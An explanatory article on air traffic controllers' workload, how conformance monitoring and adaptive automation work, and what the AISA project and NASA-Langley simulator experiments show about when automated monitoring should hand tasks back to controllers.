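# Air traffic controller workload and when automated monitoring should hand tasks back to a human

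## What controllers monitor, what workload is, and what a hand-back involves

An air traffic controller is responsible for keeping aircraft in a volume of airspace safely apart. Controllers give instructions to pilots, and they also do the less visible work of monitoring, which means repeatedly checking traffic, instructions and systems for anything that differs from what they expect. Software can now do some of this checking, and researchers in Europe and the United States have built systems that take on more or less of the work as the controller's load changes. Any such system needs rules for dividing tasks and, most importantly, for when to return a task to the controller. Judging those rules requires knowing what controllers do, what "workload" means and how well it can be measured, and how software can distinguish a stray aircraft from one that is behaving normally.

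### The en-route controller's job

En-route controllers handle flights during the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. A control centre divides its airspace into sectors and assigns a small team to each. The team must preserve separation, which means keeping any two aircraft a minimum distance apart either horizontally or vertically. Under radar, the minimum is typically 5 nautical miles (NM; 1 NM is 1.85 km) horizontally, or 3 NM near airports, and 1,000 feet vertically, or 2,000 feet in some airspace.

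The usual team is an executive controller and a planning controller. According to SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller*, an entry in an aviation-safety reference work, the executive talks to pilots, checks that they comply with instructions and keeps aircraft separated. The planner works mostly by telephone, agreeing with neighbouring sectors how traffic will enter and leave, and looks for conflicts before they reach the executive. In the entry's example, a flight enters a sector at flight level 320 (about 32,000 feet) with a requested level of 400. Another aircraft is already at 400 and will leave over the same point, so the planner sets an exit level of 380. A third aircraft will cross at 360, so the planner advises the executive to stop the climb at 340 for now. The executive then notices how fast the flight is climbing, discusses it with the planner, and clears it to 380 once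 the pilot confirms the rate.

Each of those decisions leaves something to check, such as whether an aircraft cleared to 340 levels off there, or whether a climb stays fast when the new plan relies on it. The executive is formally responsible for this checking, though each controller also watches the other's work as time allows. Newer team structures leave less attention for this second check. *A new multi-sector planner position improves task sharing*, from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's air traffic research programme, describes one planner serving up to two executives.

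Controllers check aircraft by scanning. SKYbrary's *The Area Controller* describes a controller who moves from one aircraft to the next, usually spending a second or two on each, and then starts again. Calls interrupt the scan, but the controller resumes it afterwards and continues until a break after one or two hours. No rule sets how often to check each aircraft, but controllers try not to leave any unattended for more than a minute. A flight that cruises straight through and meets no other traffic may need only two radio calls, but the controller still has to keep checking it the whole way.

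The share of a controller's job spent monitoring depends on the position. Reynolds and Hansman (2003), in *Investigating Conformance Monitoring Issues in Air Traffic Control Using Fault Detection Approaches*, contrast closely spaced parallel approaches with en-route control. On parallel approaches, a dedicated controller does almost nothing except watch for an aircraft that strays towards its neighbour. En route, monitoring competes with planning, issuing instructions, evaluating the plan and maintaining situation awareness (perceiving what is happening in the traffic, understanding it and projecting what comes next). An en-route controller solving a difficult conflict therefore has less attention left for monitoring.

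### Why workload limits a sector

Control centres cap the traffic in each sector. IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, defines this cap, called declared capacity, as the number of aircraft entering a piece of airspace in a given period. It says controller workload is the main factor in setting the cap.

Task load is the demands a situation places on the controller, such as the number of aircraft and pending actions. Workload is the mental effort a particular controller needs to meet those demands at a particular time. The same twelve aircraft take more effort for a newly qualified controller than for a veteran, and may take the veteran more effort at the end of a long session than at the start. Jean-Claude Sperandio, studying French approach controllers in 1971, found that they switched to methods that took less effort as traffic grew, which kept workload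 from rising in step with task load.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, uses simulation to estimate controller workload. Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* explains that events in a sector generate actions, actions make up tasks, and tasks add up to a task load, from which analysts estimate workload. Working controllers from the sector check the assumptions. In an example that ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, uses to present the method, a radio instruction to follow a new clearance counts as 16 units of work for the executive controller and 3 for the planner, and an aircraft's last call on leaving the sector counts as 10 and 5.

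A sector reaches its theoretical capacity when the recorded work fills 70% of the hour, or 42 minutes. In ICAO's example, a curve fitted to one simulated sector gives the executive controller's workload, in per cent, as 0.0163*x*² + 1.1526*x* for *x* flights. Workload is about 30% with twenty flights and about 72% with forty, and it reaches 70% at about 39. The squared term makes sense if conflicts drive the work, since the number of pairs of aircraft that could conflict rises from 190 with twenty aircraft to 780 with forty.

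Aircraft count is still a crude guide to workload. SafeTeam's *Human-machine collaboration in en-route operations* (2025), a report from an EU-funded project on automation in aviation, points out that a full sector can be easy to manage if the flights' routes never conflict, while a half-empty one can be hard if paths cross or the weather is bad. A centre that relies only on aircraft counts will turn away traffic it could have handled on some days and accept too much on others.

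Russo explains the remaining 30% of the hour as recuperation time and work that the simulation cannot capture as separate events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. A monitoring tool might relieve controllers of this scanning, but the recorded minutes don't include it, so they would not fall even if a machine took over all of it. They might even rise, because an alert is an event and dealing with it takes time.

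### Measuring workload, and what the measures miss

Researchers can measure the workload of a task by asking the person doing it, testing how much capacity that person has left, or recording signals from the body.

The best-known workload questionnaire is NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Despite its name, it measures workload in the sense used here. After a task, the person rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the task went. In the full version, the person also picks which item in each of the fifteen possible pairs contributed more to the workload, and these choices set the weights for an average. Many researchers skip the weights. The questionnaire is easy to give and understand, but because people fill it in afterwards, a middling score for a quiet hour may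 hide three frantic minutes. Two controllers can also mean different things by 60. With simpler scales, controllers give a rating from one to five every few minutes as they work. These ratings capture the peaks but interrupt the controller during them.

A secondary task measures spare capacity. The person does the main job and also, for example, presses a button whenever a light comes on. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main job is taking more attention. This works only if the person puts the main job first. It can also miss some kinds of effort, since watching for a light interferes with watching a screen far more than with speaking on the radio. The method is suited to simulators, because nobody would add an artificial distraction to a live sector.

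Physiological signals include heart rate and its variability, pupil size, eye movements and electrical activity in the brain. They can be measured continuously without questioning the controller, which makes them attractive for a system that has to react during work. However, factors other than workload also affect them. Display brightness changes pupil size, talking and breathing change heart rhythm, and fatigue and stress affect most of the signals. Baselines also differ between people, so a system usually has to be calibrated to the individual.

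These methods can give different results for the same half-hour, and there is no reference instrument to show which is right. The choice of method depends on the purpose. A questionnaire at the end of a run can help compare two designs, but it comes too late to trigger a machine to take over a task during the run. The same doubts apply when someone uses workload scores as evidence for approving a system.

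### Too much work and too little

Overload is the familiar danger. A controller with more to do than time allows takes longer to complete each scan, plans less far ahead, and can miss a deviation that is visible on the screen.

Too little work also does harm, because people watching for rare events start to miss them. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial and report the rare occasions when it jumped a double step. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by an American expert panel, puts monitoring and detecting unexpected, infrequent events first in its list of controllers' vulnerabilities. This is a problem for any plan to have controllers supervise automation, because supervising a reliable machine consists largely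 of waiting for rare events.

EUROCONTROL's workload bands run from "very light", at up to 10 recorded minutes an hour, to "overload", at 42 and above. They set a maximum but no minimum, which reflects the usual concern with too much work rather than too little. That is reasonable for deciding how many flights to admit, but a tool that moves a controller from the middle of the scale towards the bottom does not necessarily make the sector safer.

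### How conformance monitoring works

Machines already do conformance monitoring, which means comparing an aircraft's observed flight with its cleared or planned flight and flagging deviations. Reynolds and Hansman treat this as fault detection, the engineering problem of noticing that a system has stopped behaving as it should. The software works out an expected state (where the aircraft should be, and perhaps its heading or height) from the clearance, and takes an observed state from radar or from data the aircraft transmits. It raises an alert when the difference between the two passes a threshold. Coflight Cloud Services, a French and Italian data service for control centres, checks an aircraft's lateral, vertical and speed behaviour against thresholds in this way.

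The hard part is setting the threshold, because even conforming aircraft wander. Wind, navigation equipment, the pilot's or autopilot's handling, and radar errors all add scatter. A threshold within that scatter triggers false alerts, while one far outside it lets a real deviation grow before triggering an alert.

A small calculation shows the trade-off. An aircraft cruising at 425 knots that turns 10° off its route drifts sideways at about 0.02 NM a second, so Reynolds and Hansman find that a threshold of 1 NM catches it after about 50 seconds and one of 2.5 NM after about 125. In their flight test of a Boeing 737, radar reports during normal flight had a standard deviation of roughly 0.375 NM across the track. Suppose these errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If the sector holds 15 aircraft, all conforming, with a radar report on each every 12 seconds, there are 4,500 reports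 an hour.

| Threshold | Time to detect the 10° turn | Conforming reports beyond the threshold | False detections an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 NM | about 40 s | 4.6% | about 205 |
| 1 NM | about 50 s | 0.8% | about 34 |
| 1.5 NM | about 75 s | 0.006% | about 1 in 3.5 hours |
| 2.5 NM | about 125 s | practically none | practically none |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 NM to 1 NM detects the turn 25 seconds sooner, but increases false detections from one in half a shift to one every two minutes. These figures are illustrative. Real errors tend to persist from one report to the next, so false detections would arrive in clusters, and the scatter comes from about ten minutes of flight by one modern aircraft. Older types can stray much further. Reynolds and Hansman compare an Airbus A320 that stayed within 0.4 NM of a route with a 1960s-era Boeing 737 that strayed more than 2.5 NM from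 the same one. Designers who have to set a single threshold for every aircraft therefore choose a large one. The American en-route computer of the time allowed 8 NM at common cruising levels, so it would have taken about six and a half minutes to detect the 10° turn.

Better data eases the trade-off. When Reynolds and Hansman used position, heading and bank angle from the aircraft, updated every second, they could detect the turn in 5 to 15 seconds with few false alarms, compared with 60 to 85 seconds with radar. But this was on a straight leg, where the expected state is obvious. At a turning point or in a climb, the software has to predict when the aircraft will begin the manoeuvre and how sharply it will fly it, and even conforming aircraft deviate widely from the prediction. The American system widened its limit to 12 NM near turns and stopped checking height during climbs and descents.

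An expected state can also be wrong. SKYbrary mentions alerts that arise because the controller gave an instruction by radio and did not update the aircraft's label on the screen. The aircraft is following the instruction, but the system still has the old clearance. Conformance monitoring therefore adds some work, since the controller has to keep the system's information current.

Controllers seem to want these tools despite the false alerts. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015), on a project to improve conformance monitoring, records that controllers in trials found the alerts useful and thought they improved situation awareness. They considered the alerts essential in free-route airspace, where flights do not follow a fixed network and nobody can remember every route. The report also recommends fewer false alerts about route and level, a way to silence nuisance alerts,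 and a confirmation time before an alert appears, to give the pilot time to carry out the clearance. It gives a workload reduction of at least 9.53%, taken from a separate SESAR project on performance and architecture. That precision is hard to take seriously because workload is so difficult to measure, and the controllers' own account of what helped and what annoyed them is better evidence.

### Which part of a task the machine does

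A designer can automate all of a monitoring task or only parts of it. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed four stages that can be automated separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. When an aircraft is off its route, for example, radar acquires its position, the conformance software analyses it, and somebody chooses a corrective heading and transmits it. A conventional alerting tool covers the first two stages and leaves the others to the controller. Deciding which further monitoring tasks a machine could take requires detailed task analysis.

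Each stage can also be automated to different degrees. For decisions, the National Research Council uses a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes within a set time, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the human. The panel argues for lower levels where the outcome is less certain. Passing an aircraft to the next controller is predictable enough to automate heavily. An instruction to a pilot is less predictable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may get it wrong.

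The division of tasks between controller and machine can change during a shift. In adaptive automation, the system makes the change while work is under way, whereas in adaptable automation the human decides when to make it. Either can use modes of operation, each of which defines a division of tasks and authority and has rules for entering and leaving it. An adaptive system also needs a trigger, which is the measured condition that causes the change, such as a traffic count, a drop in performance, or a physiological signal.

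Adaptable automation keeps the controller in charge, and no task moves without warning. But the controller has to notice being overloaded and act on it when they have the least attention to spare. Adaptive automation spares the controller that decision, but it can act on a bad measurement, and a task that moves unexpectedly may end up with nobody doing it. It also depends on a well-chosen threshold, since a trigger set too low moves tasks unnecessarily and one set too high brings help late. When the system takes a task, the workload it measures falls, so it gives the task back and workload rises again. This cycle can repeat unless the rule for returning tasks differs from the rule for taking them.

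### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who supervise automation instead of doing the task themselves tend to become less aware of the situation and less ready to act, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris demonstrated it in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system gave different levels of help and then failed. Compared with people who had done the task by hand, those who had used full automation understood the situation less well before the failure and took longer to make decisions after it.

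Scanning the traffic helps controllers find deviations, and it also refreshes their knowledge of where each aircraft is and what it will do next. Without the scan, that knowledge goes out of date, even if the machine finds every deviation. This need not contradict the SESAR trials, where controllers felt more aware with alerts than without, because they were still controlling the traffic and the alerts were an addition. The risk grows when the machine's checking replaces the controller's own.

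### Three kinds of hand-back

A hand-back is the return of a task from machine to controller. An alert about one aircraft, a planned change of mode, or a failure can cause one, and each places quite different demands on the controller.

With an alert, the machine goes on monitoring everything else and the controller receives a single problem, already located, but has little time to solve it. Suppose two aircraft fly parallel tracks 8 NM apart at the same level and one turns 10° towards the other, at the speed used above. The distance between them falls to the 5 NM minimum after about 150 seconds. An alert when the aircraft is 1 NM off track leaves nearly 100 seconds, and an alert at 2.5 NM leaves about 25. In that time the controller has to notice the alert, work out what is happening, and choose and transmit an instruction. The crew then has to respond and the aircraft has to start turning.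 Controllers may not notice the alert, and the SESAR report recommends a better display for level alerts so that controllers reliably detect them.

In a planned change of mode, a trigger or the controller's own choice ends the automated mode, and the controller takes back a whole function, such as conformance monitoring of every aircraft in the sector. This can happen without a fault, and the system can give notice. The difficulty is rebuilding a mental picture of the traffic. At a second or two per aircraft, checking the positions of fifteen aircraft takes 15 to 30 seconds. Learning which clearances are pending and which pairs of aircraft will need attention takes longer. Controllers do something similar whenever they relieve a colleague, but the colleague can explain the traffic and stay for a few minutes.

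A failure also returns the whole function to the controller, but without notice and at a time nobody chose. Analysts can estimate how often known components will break, but the National Research Council doubts that any of them would have foreseen the construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach control facility with a backhoe. The controller's awareness fades during the hours when the automation works well, and a failure exposes that loss, so the panel understates the problem when it remarks that automation is rarely a human factors concern unless it fails or behaves in an unintended way. Controllers will notice a power cut, but they may not realise that a conformance monitor has stopped and the task has come back to them, because a working monitor also produces no alerts when every aircraft is on course.

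## The AISA project: which monitoring tasks a machine can take over

Besides monitoring conformance, controllers look for conflicts, check that climbing aircraft will reach their exit levels in time, and keep track of which flights to pass to the next sector. AISA, short for "AI Situational Awareness Foundation for Advancing Automation", was a European research project that tried to automate as many of these checks as it could. It ran from June 2020 to November 2022 and cost €990,125, all paid by the EU, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking. The University of Zagreb coordinated the work of four other universities, a consultancy and Skyguide, which provides air traffic control in Switzerland.

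### The argument for automating monitoring

Radišić, Andraši and colleagues (2020) report in *The Proposal of a Concept of Artificial Situational Awareness in ATC* that en-route delay in Europe rose by 104% in 2018, while traffic grew by only 3.8%. The main cause was a lack of control capacity, which they trace to controllers' workload. Earlier projects had mostly automated isolated tasks, such as detecting conflicts. Radišić and colleagues wanted software that maintained a picture of the whole sector, so that many different checks could use it and the software could explain its conclusions.

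The AISA team chose to automate monitoring because of earlier experiments by David Kaber and colleagues. People in those experiments had better situation awareness when automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information. Radišić and colleagues conclude that automation will help most if it takes over monitoring and leaves higher-level decisions to people.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Radar already gathers most of the information a controller needs. Comparing a flight's level with its clearance, or working out whether two flights will come too close, is analysis, and automating analysis helped awareness less. A better argument for automating these checks is that software, unlike the people in Mackworth's experiment, does not get worse at spotting rare events over time.

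In the concept paper, Radišić and colleagues also concede that watching automation is hard work, citing vigilance experiments in which people found monitoring demanding. If a controller has to watch the machine that watches the traffic, automation may change the workload without reducing it. They therefore want automation to monitor itself as far as possible and to degrade gracefully, losing functions one at a time instead of stopping all at once. They expect some out-of-the-loop problem to remain at high levels of automation, even if the level of automation is varied and training is improved, as two other European projects, MINIMA and AUTOPACE, respectively propose.

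### Which tasks, and who would do them

Using a 2007 analysis of controllers' work, Radišić and colleagues list seven kinds of monitoring that a machine could take over:

- following incoming traffic and projecting where each flight will be
- finding and solving problems with the way flights enter, cross and leave the sector, and warning of any that remain unsolved
- exchanging information with aircraft and keeping a current record of what each one intends to do
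- checking that aircraft conform to their planned trajectories
- identifying conflicts, recognising what the controller does about them, and raising an alert if that will not work
- finding opportunities for better service, such as a more direct route
- tracking bad weather and restricted airspace, and projecting how they will change

Some of these tasks go beyond monitoring in the usual sense, because solving an exit problem involves a decision and requesting information from an aircraft is an action.

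The conflict task is the most ambitious because the software would check the controller as well as the aircraft. A planner does this informally by glancing at what the executive is doing, but can also ask what the executive intends. Suppose a controller has seen a conflict and plans to turn one of the aircraft in three minutes. Software that has data only on the traffic and the instructions given so far cannot distinguish this controller from one who has missed the conflict.

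In a sector team today, the executive and the planner each know the traffic, how tired they are, how their colleague is coping and whether the equipment is working. The equipment has almost no such information about the controllers. Radišić and colleagues proposed making the software a third member of the team. It would estimate each controller's probable state from the traffic situation, and tasks would move among the three as their states changed. If part of the automation failed, the team would reallocate the work and carry on. No member would need the complete picture as long as the three partial pictures overlapped enough for safe operation. The concept paper does not specify how much overlap is enough.

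### How the prototype works

The prototype combines rules with machine learning. *Creating an ATC knowledge graph in support of the artificial situational awareness* (Schrefl, Neumayr and colleagues, 2022) explains that neural networks can learn from data but do not show how they reach a result, while rule-based systems are transparent but often cannot learn. AISA uses learned modules to make individual predictions, then applies rules to those predictions and the recorded facts to draw conclusions about the traffic.

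The facts sit in a knowledge graph, a database that stores things and the relationships between them. A flight, for example, has links to its callsign, its position, its current level and the level to which the controller has cleared it. The system processes traffic in these steps:

1. It takes in data on aircraft and airspace. Schrefl and colleagues used the OpenSky Network, which collects signals from aircraft, and EUROCONTROL's traffic data. For the experiments they used recordings from a simulator.
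2. A program converts the data into a common format, with a vocabulary from two international standards for aviation data. Automatic checks catch some errors, such as a flight level entered as text instead of a number.
3. The system builds a new graph for each moment of the traffic, so earlier moments remain available for comparison.
4. Three machine-learning modules predict trajectories, detect conflicts and estimate how complex the traffic is. Their outputs go into the graph, along with information about how each module was trained and how well it performs.
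5. Rules and queries search the graph and produce statements about the traffic, which the system can display to a controller.

A central control program runs the components repeatedly. Hartmann (2022), in *Schema-Aware RDF-to-Prolog Mapping for the AISA Project*, a master's thesis from the project, describes the machine's situation awareness as the result of repeated queries at short intervals. "Awareness" has a much narrower meaning here than it does for people, since the software is "aware" that a flight is climbing if a query returns that statement at the right time.

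Much of the work went into knowledge that the data standards don't cover, including control procedures, agreements with neighbouring centres, aircraft performance and sector capacity. Schrefl and colleagues interviewed controllers, watched them work, and added only what the chosen tasks needed. They mention a rule of thumb that a viable knowledge graph takes 10,000 people to build, and they consider the effort prohibitive even if that figure is ten times too high. The standards reduce this effort for other centres, but the rules describe procedures in a specific airspace, so another centre would have to rewrite some of them.

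### Following a cleared level through the system

Suppose a controller clears a flight at level 320 to climb to 340. Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness*, give the rule for checking the climb. The flight counts as climbing towards its cleared level if its current level is not yet the cleared level, its previous level was lower than its current one, and its vertical rate is not zero. A flight that was at 320 in the previous graph and is at 322 and still climbing in the latest one meets all three conditions. Hartmann points out that a single query is not enough, because the rule has to compare two moments.

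Taken literally, the three conditions would also hold for an aircraft that climbed past flight level 340. The system reports that case separately, as a "flight level bust".

The timing of a notification also matters. A statement that the flight is not at its cleared level is useless until the crew has had time to start the climb, but a minute later it may describe a real deviation. Samardžić and colleagues found that the software usually identified a situation sooner than the controllers did, but they warn that immediate notification could waste the controller's attention. The designer faces the same trade-off as with a conformance threshold, but sets a delay instead of a distance.

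Other checks need some arithmetic. If the same flight is 60 NM from its exit point at 480 knots, it will arrive in 7.5 minutes. To leave the sector at level 380, it has to climb 6,000 feet in that time, so the check passes if its present rate of climb is at least 800 feet a minute. The calculation uses a constant rate, but jets usually climb more slowly as they get higher, so a flight can pass the check early and fail it later.

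Conflict detection depends on a machine-learning module that takes each aircraft's position, heading, altitude, speed and vertical rate and predicts how close each pair will come and when. Rules then discard predictions of no interest to a controller, such as a closest distance of 25 NM.

The AISA prototype also monitors its own automation by running checks on the module. *Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System*, by Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues, describes tasks that compare the module's inputs with the statistics of its training data, and its outputs with simple calculations. If the module receives traffic data unlike anything in its training set, or predicts a conflict between aircraft that are flying apart, the system can flag the prediction as doubtful.

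### Results on recorded traffic

The project's operating concept listed 57 tasks, and the team automated 46 of them. Most of these were monitoring tasks, with some prediction and decision-making, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's service for publishing research results. "Automated" means that the software produced the outputs from traffic data, not that a control centre could hand the tasks over to it. Tukarić and colleagues note the prototype did not run in real time and its parts were not fully integrated.

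Processing one traffic picture took about five seconds, roughly as long as a controller's screen takes to refresh. According to CORDIS, this shows great potential for real-time use. But that speed leaves little margin for busier traffic.

The conflict-detection module had an accuracy of 70%, and Häusler Hermann, Vetter and colleagues found some of its predictions inaccurate or inconsistent (*Deliverable 5.2*, 2022). An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which pairs of aircraft it covers. For example, 27 aircraft in a sector form 351 pairs. If four of those pairs were in conflict, a module that never predicted a conflict would be useless but still correct for about 99% of the pairs. Project coordinator Tomislav Radišić told the SESAR Joint Undertaking in 2022 that the learned models predicted every serious conflict, provided they had a large enough training set. The 70% is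 the more cautious figure, and a controller who received predictions of that quality would have to spend time checking them.

### Comparing the software with controllers

Samardžić and colleagues compared the software with people, using recordings of 20 licensed Skyguide controllers working in a simulator. Each controller did a training run, a light-traffic run and four main exercises, lasting between 5 and 23 minutes with 19 to 32 aircraft. The exercises included planned surprises. In one, a pilot flew through a cleared level. In others, pilots did not follow the first instruction to change speed or descend, or a military area became active and traffic had to avoid it. The researchers randomly chose 20 of the 80 main exercises and counted how often the controllers and the software dealt with five kinds of situation.

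| Situation | Cases | Handled by controllers | Identified by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot does not comply | 458 | 440 (96.1%) | 458 |
| Flight due for transfer to the next sector | 307 | 303 (98.7%) | 307 |
| New flight to mark as accepted on its label | 533 | 529 (99.2%) | 533 |
| Restricted airspace | 120 | 119 (99.2%) | 120 |
| Conflict | 78 | 62 (79.5%) | 68 (87.2%) |

The software did at least as well in every row, but its test was easier because it only had to produce the right output, while the controllers had to act. The researchers counted a controller as having lost awareness if they did not start to correct a deviation within 30 seconds, or if they let the simulator's short-term conflict alert go off about two minutes before a predicted loss of separation. In either case the controller might have noticed the problem and put it off to deal with something more urgent. The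 software's perfect score for new flights is even weaker evidence, because controllers had to mark the right label, while the software only had to report that a flight had made its first call and could not check the label.

The simulator also put the controllers at a disadvantage. They knew the airspace but not the equipment, which lacked some of the warnings they have at work. There was no planner, so each executive controller did both jobs. Samardžić and colleagues say it would be inappropriate to compare these results with controllers' performance in real operations. Across all five situations, the difference between people and software was only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.045), in a sample of only 20 exercises.

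The table leaves out false alarms, which matter a lot for workload. Software that reported a conflict for every pair of aircraft would miss no conflicts, but many of its reports would be false. Häusler Hermann and colleagues found that both the controllers and the system missed real conflicts and reported ones that did not exist. They judged the system better than the controllers at noticing unexpected events, such as an aircraft not following its clearance. This fits the table, where non-compliance accounts for the largest share of the controllers' failures.

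In a later article on the project, CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, Radišić says that the system had no lapses in situation awareness. The ten missed conflicts contradict this. Samardžić and colleagues claim instead that the software can make up for every human lapse. For conflicts, that depends on whether the software and the controllers miss the same ones. The controllers missed 16 of the 78 conflicts and the software missed 10, so together they could miss anywhere from none to ten. If their misses were unrelated, about two conflicts would get past both, a large improvement on 16. But the published totals do not show how many conflicts both missed, and their misses may well overlap if the same conflicts are hard for both.

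### When the machine spoke to the controllers

In a second simulator experiment, controllers received information from the system while they worked. Häusler Hermann and colleagues report that controllers detected some conflicts earlier and solved them faster than without it. This is the best evidence from AISA that automated monitoring can help a controller, though the experiment used an early version of the system.

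The information came as spoken messages, which distracted controllers and added to their workload because they already listen to pilots on the radio. Radišić told CORDIS that controllers generally disliked the messages because they expect only pilots to talk to them. Some controllers also found that the information came too early. An early warning leaves more room for an efficient solution, but a controller with three more urgent problems has to remember it or deal with it again later.

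The messages were also recordings, which the team played when it thought they were relevant. The experiment therefore tested whether well-chosen information helps, and gives little evidence of how controllers would cope with a system that decided for itself when to send messages and sometimes raised false alarms. Half of the controllers were willing to trust future AI-based tools, about a third were neutral and a fifth were negative.

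According to CORDIS, controllers judged their own situation awareness more critically when they were aware of the machine's. This could correct overconfidence, but it could also lead controllers to doubt a sound picture of the traffic because the software's picture differs.

### What AISA left open about modes and hand-back

In the concept paper, Radišić and colleagues promise that tasks will move between people and machine, but they do not define any modes of operation. Nor do they say what level of load or fatigue would move a task, which task would go first, how much notice the controller would get, or when the task would come back. The experiments did not settle these points either. In the first, the software worked on recordings. In the second, the controllers remained in charge of the traffic and the machine only informed them, so they never had to take back a function.

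Moving tasks according to the controller's state also requires a way to assess that state. In the first experiment, Häusler Hermann and colleagues found that controllers who kept their awareness were less fixated on particular aircraft or conflicts than those who lost it, and filtered out unimportant information better. An eye tracker might therefore detect when a controller is losing awareness. But a difference between groups does not show that gaze can reliably trigger a transfer of tasks for an individual controller at a given moment.

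Tukarić and colleagues rated the prototype's awareness on a scale from 0 to 5 and gave it a conditional 5, the level at which a system distinguishes itself and its environment from a group of peers. The peers here are neighbouring control organisations, which the software takes into account because their agreed exit levels are in the graph. The rating does not depend on any knowledge of how the controller is coping, so it does not show that the prototype is the third team member described in the concept paper. The rating is also generous, because the researchers used the best-performing component to represent the whole system at each level.

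The prototype is most useful for working out how to hand tasks back after a failure. Most checks use explicit rules, so a fault in the conflict module need not stop the system from checking climbs and exit levels. When the module's output fails a plausibility check, the software could alert the controller that conflict detection is unreliable and has to be done by hand. This form of graceful degradation would need both a rule for how many doubtful predictions justify a hand-back and a display that makes the change obvious. The project team and its advisory board held a workshop on risks on 8 March 2022, and the risk assessment proposed safety measures, according to CORDIS. The risk assessment report is not on CORDIS's list of the project's public deliverables.

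AISA measured awareness much more thoroughly than workload. Samardžić and colleagues asked controllers about their workload at regular intervals, but their comparison includes no workload results. Häusler Hermann and colleagues list only one main finding about workload, that spoken messages increased it. Radišić told the SESAR Joint Undertaking that automating monitoring could help raise sector capacity. That may be right, but nobody in the project showed that a controller with the system could safely handle more aircraft.

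A successor project, AWARE, is addressing several of these gaps. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers June 2024 to May 2025, describes plans to track where controllers look and how they use their workstations, and to estimate their intentions and workload. Estimates of intent might let software distinguish a controller who has a plan for a conflict from one who has not seen it. AWARE is also meant to detect when a controller is losing situation awareness and help that person regain it. Its automation is meant to be adaptable, with controllers choosing which actions the assistant completes, whereas AISA's concept reassigned tasks according to the state of each team member. In May 2025, the researchers were still developing the modes of collaboration between controller and machine.

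## NASA's simulator experiments: how the automated task and changing traffic affect workload

In experiments at North Carolina State University and NASA's Langley Research Center, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) moved tasks between controller and machine during a session, which AISA's experiments twenty years later did not do. Their rule, described in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, turned automation on when a person seemed overloaded and off again when the load eased. They wanted to know whether this switching works equally well for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Earlier experiments had mostly applied adaptive automation to monitoring and manual tracking, so there was little evidence about analysis and decisions.

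### A simplified traffic task

Forty students took part in the main experiment, with about an hour of training each. In the simulation, called Multitask, aircraft took one to two minutes to reach an airport at the centre of a radar display. Students had to clear each aircraft to land before it arrived or collided with another. One click opened a communication link, which took about 7 seconds, and a second click issued the clearance, which took about 23 seconds. Students could see the display only through a small window, which they moved to find aircraft. Five or six aircraft were present at any time, and clearing all of them was nearly impossible.

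Eight students did everything by hand. The others worked in four groups of eight, each with automation for one stage:

- For information acquisition, the computer moved the window around the display in an inward spiral and could lock on to an aircraft when it found one.
- For information analysis, a table listed every aircraft with its speed, its distance from the airport and any risk of collision.
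- For decision-making, a list ranked the aircraft by priority, with possible collisions first and then those closest to the airport.
- For action implementation, students clicked once instead of twice, and the computer issued the clearance as soon as the link was open.

### The rule for switching

A secondary task measured workload. On another screen, a pointer sometimes drifted out of a green zone, and the student pressed a key to bring it back. The share of deviations corrected measured the student's spare capacity.

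The researchers first calculated the average and standard deviation of each student's practice scores. During the experiment, automation came on when the student's score fell more than one standard deviation below that average. Manual control returned when the score rose to one standard deviation above it. Changes took effect only at the end of a minute, and students got no warning. An experimenter heard a beep through an earpiece and pressed a key to make the switch.

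The gap between the two limits helps prevent rapid switching back and forth, but the rule was applied to a single minute's score. If those scores follow a bell curve, about one minute in six will fall below the lower limit even when workload has not changed.

The instructions were also a problem, because they told students to divide their attention equally between the two tasks, while this kind of measure requires them to put the main task first. In the second trial, gauge scores fell, automation stayed on for longer and students cleared more aircraft under automation. Kaber and colleagues suggest that students may have been tired, or may have moved their attention from the gauge to the aircraft. If they moved their attention, the trigger was responding to changed priorities rather than overload.

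### Why the stage mattered

On the main task, students whose actions were automated tended to clear the largest share of aircraft while the automation was on, although the difference between groups was only marginally significant. In the second trial, they also did better when the automation was off than the students who had worked by hand throughout.

Automating the search for aircraft also worked well. During automated periods, gauge scores were higher when the search or the actions were automated than when the analysis was. Students with automated search also reported less time pressure than those with automated analysis or actions, perhaps because the computer set the pace.

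Automated analysis had the opposite of its intended effect. Students did worse on the gauge with the table on the screen than without it. The table gave them more to read and think about, but they still had to find each aircraft and click on it twice. Automation frees time when it removes a step, but a display that adds advice takes time to use and may not save as much as it takes.

This kept the switching rule from working, because the rule assumed that automation would reduce workload. Suppose a student corrects 70% of deviations on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Automation comes on below 60% and goes off at 80%. If the table holds the student's score at around 65%, the score rarely reaches 80%, and the student stays with the tool that is causing the load. The group with automated analysis did switch less often than the group with automated actions.

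Differences in traffic weaken the comparison between stages. The simulation presented five aircraft at a time to the groups with automated search or actions, and six to the groups with automated analysis or decisions. Kaber and colleagues chose these numbers to even out workload, using ratings from only four people, so some of the advantage may come from lighter traffic. Overall workload on NASA-TLX did not differ significantly between any adaptive group and the manual group. No group had its form of automation on all the time, so the results cannot separate the benefit of switching it on and off from the benefit of having it.

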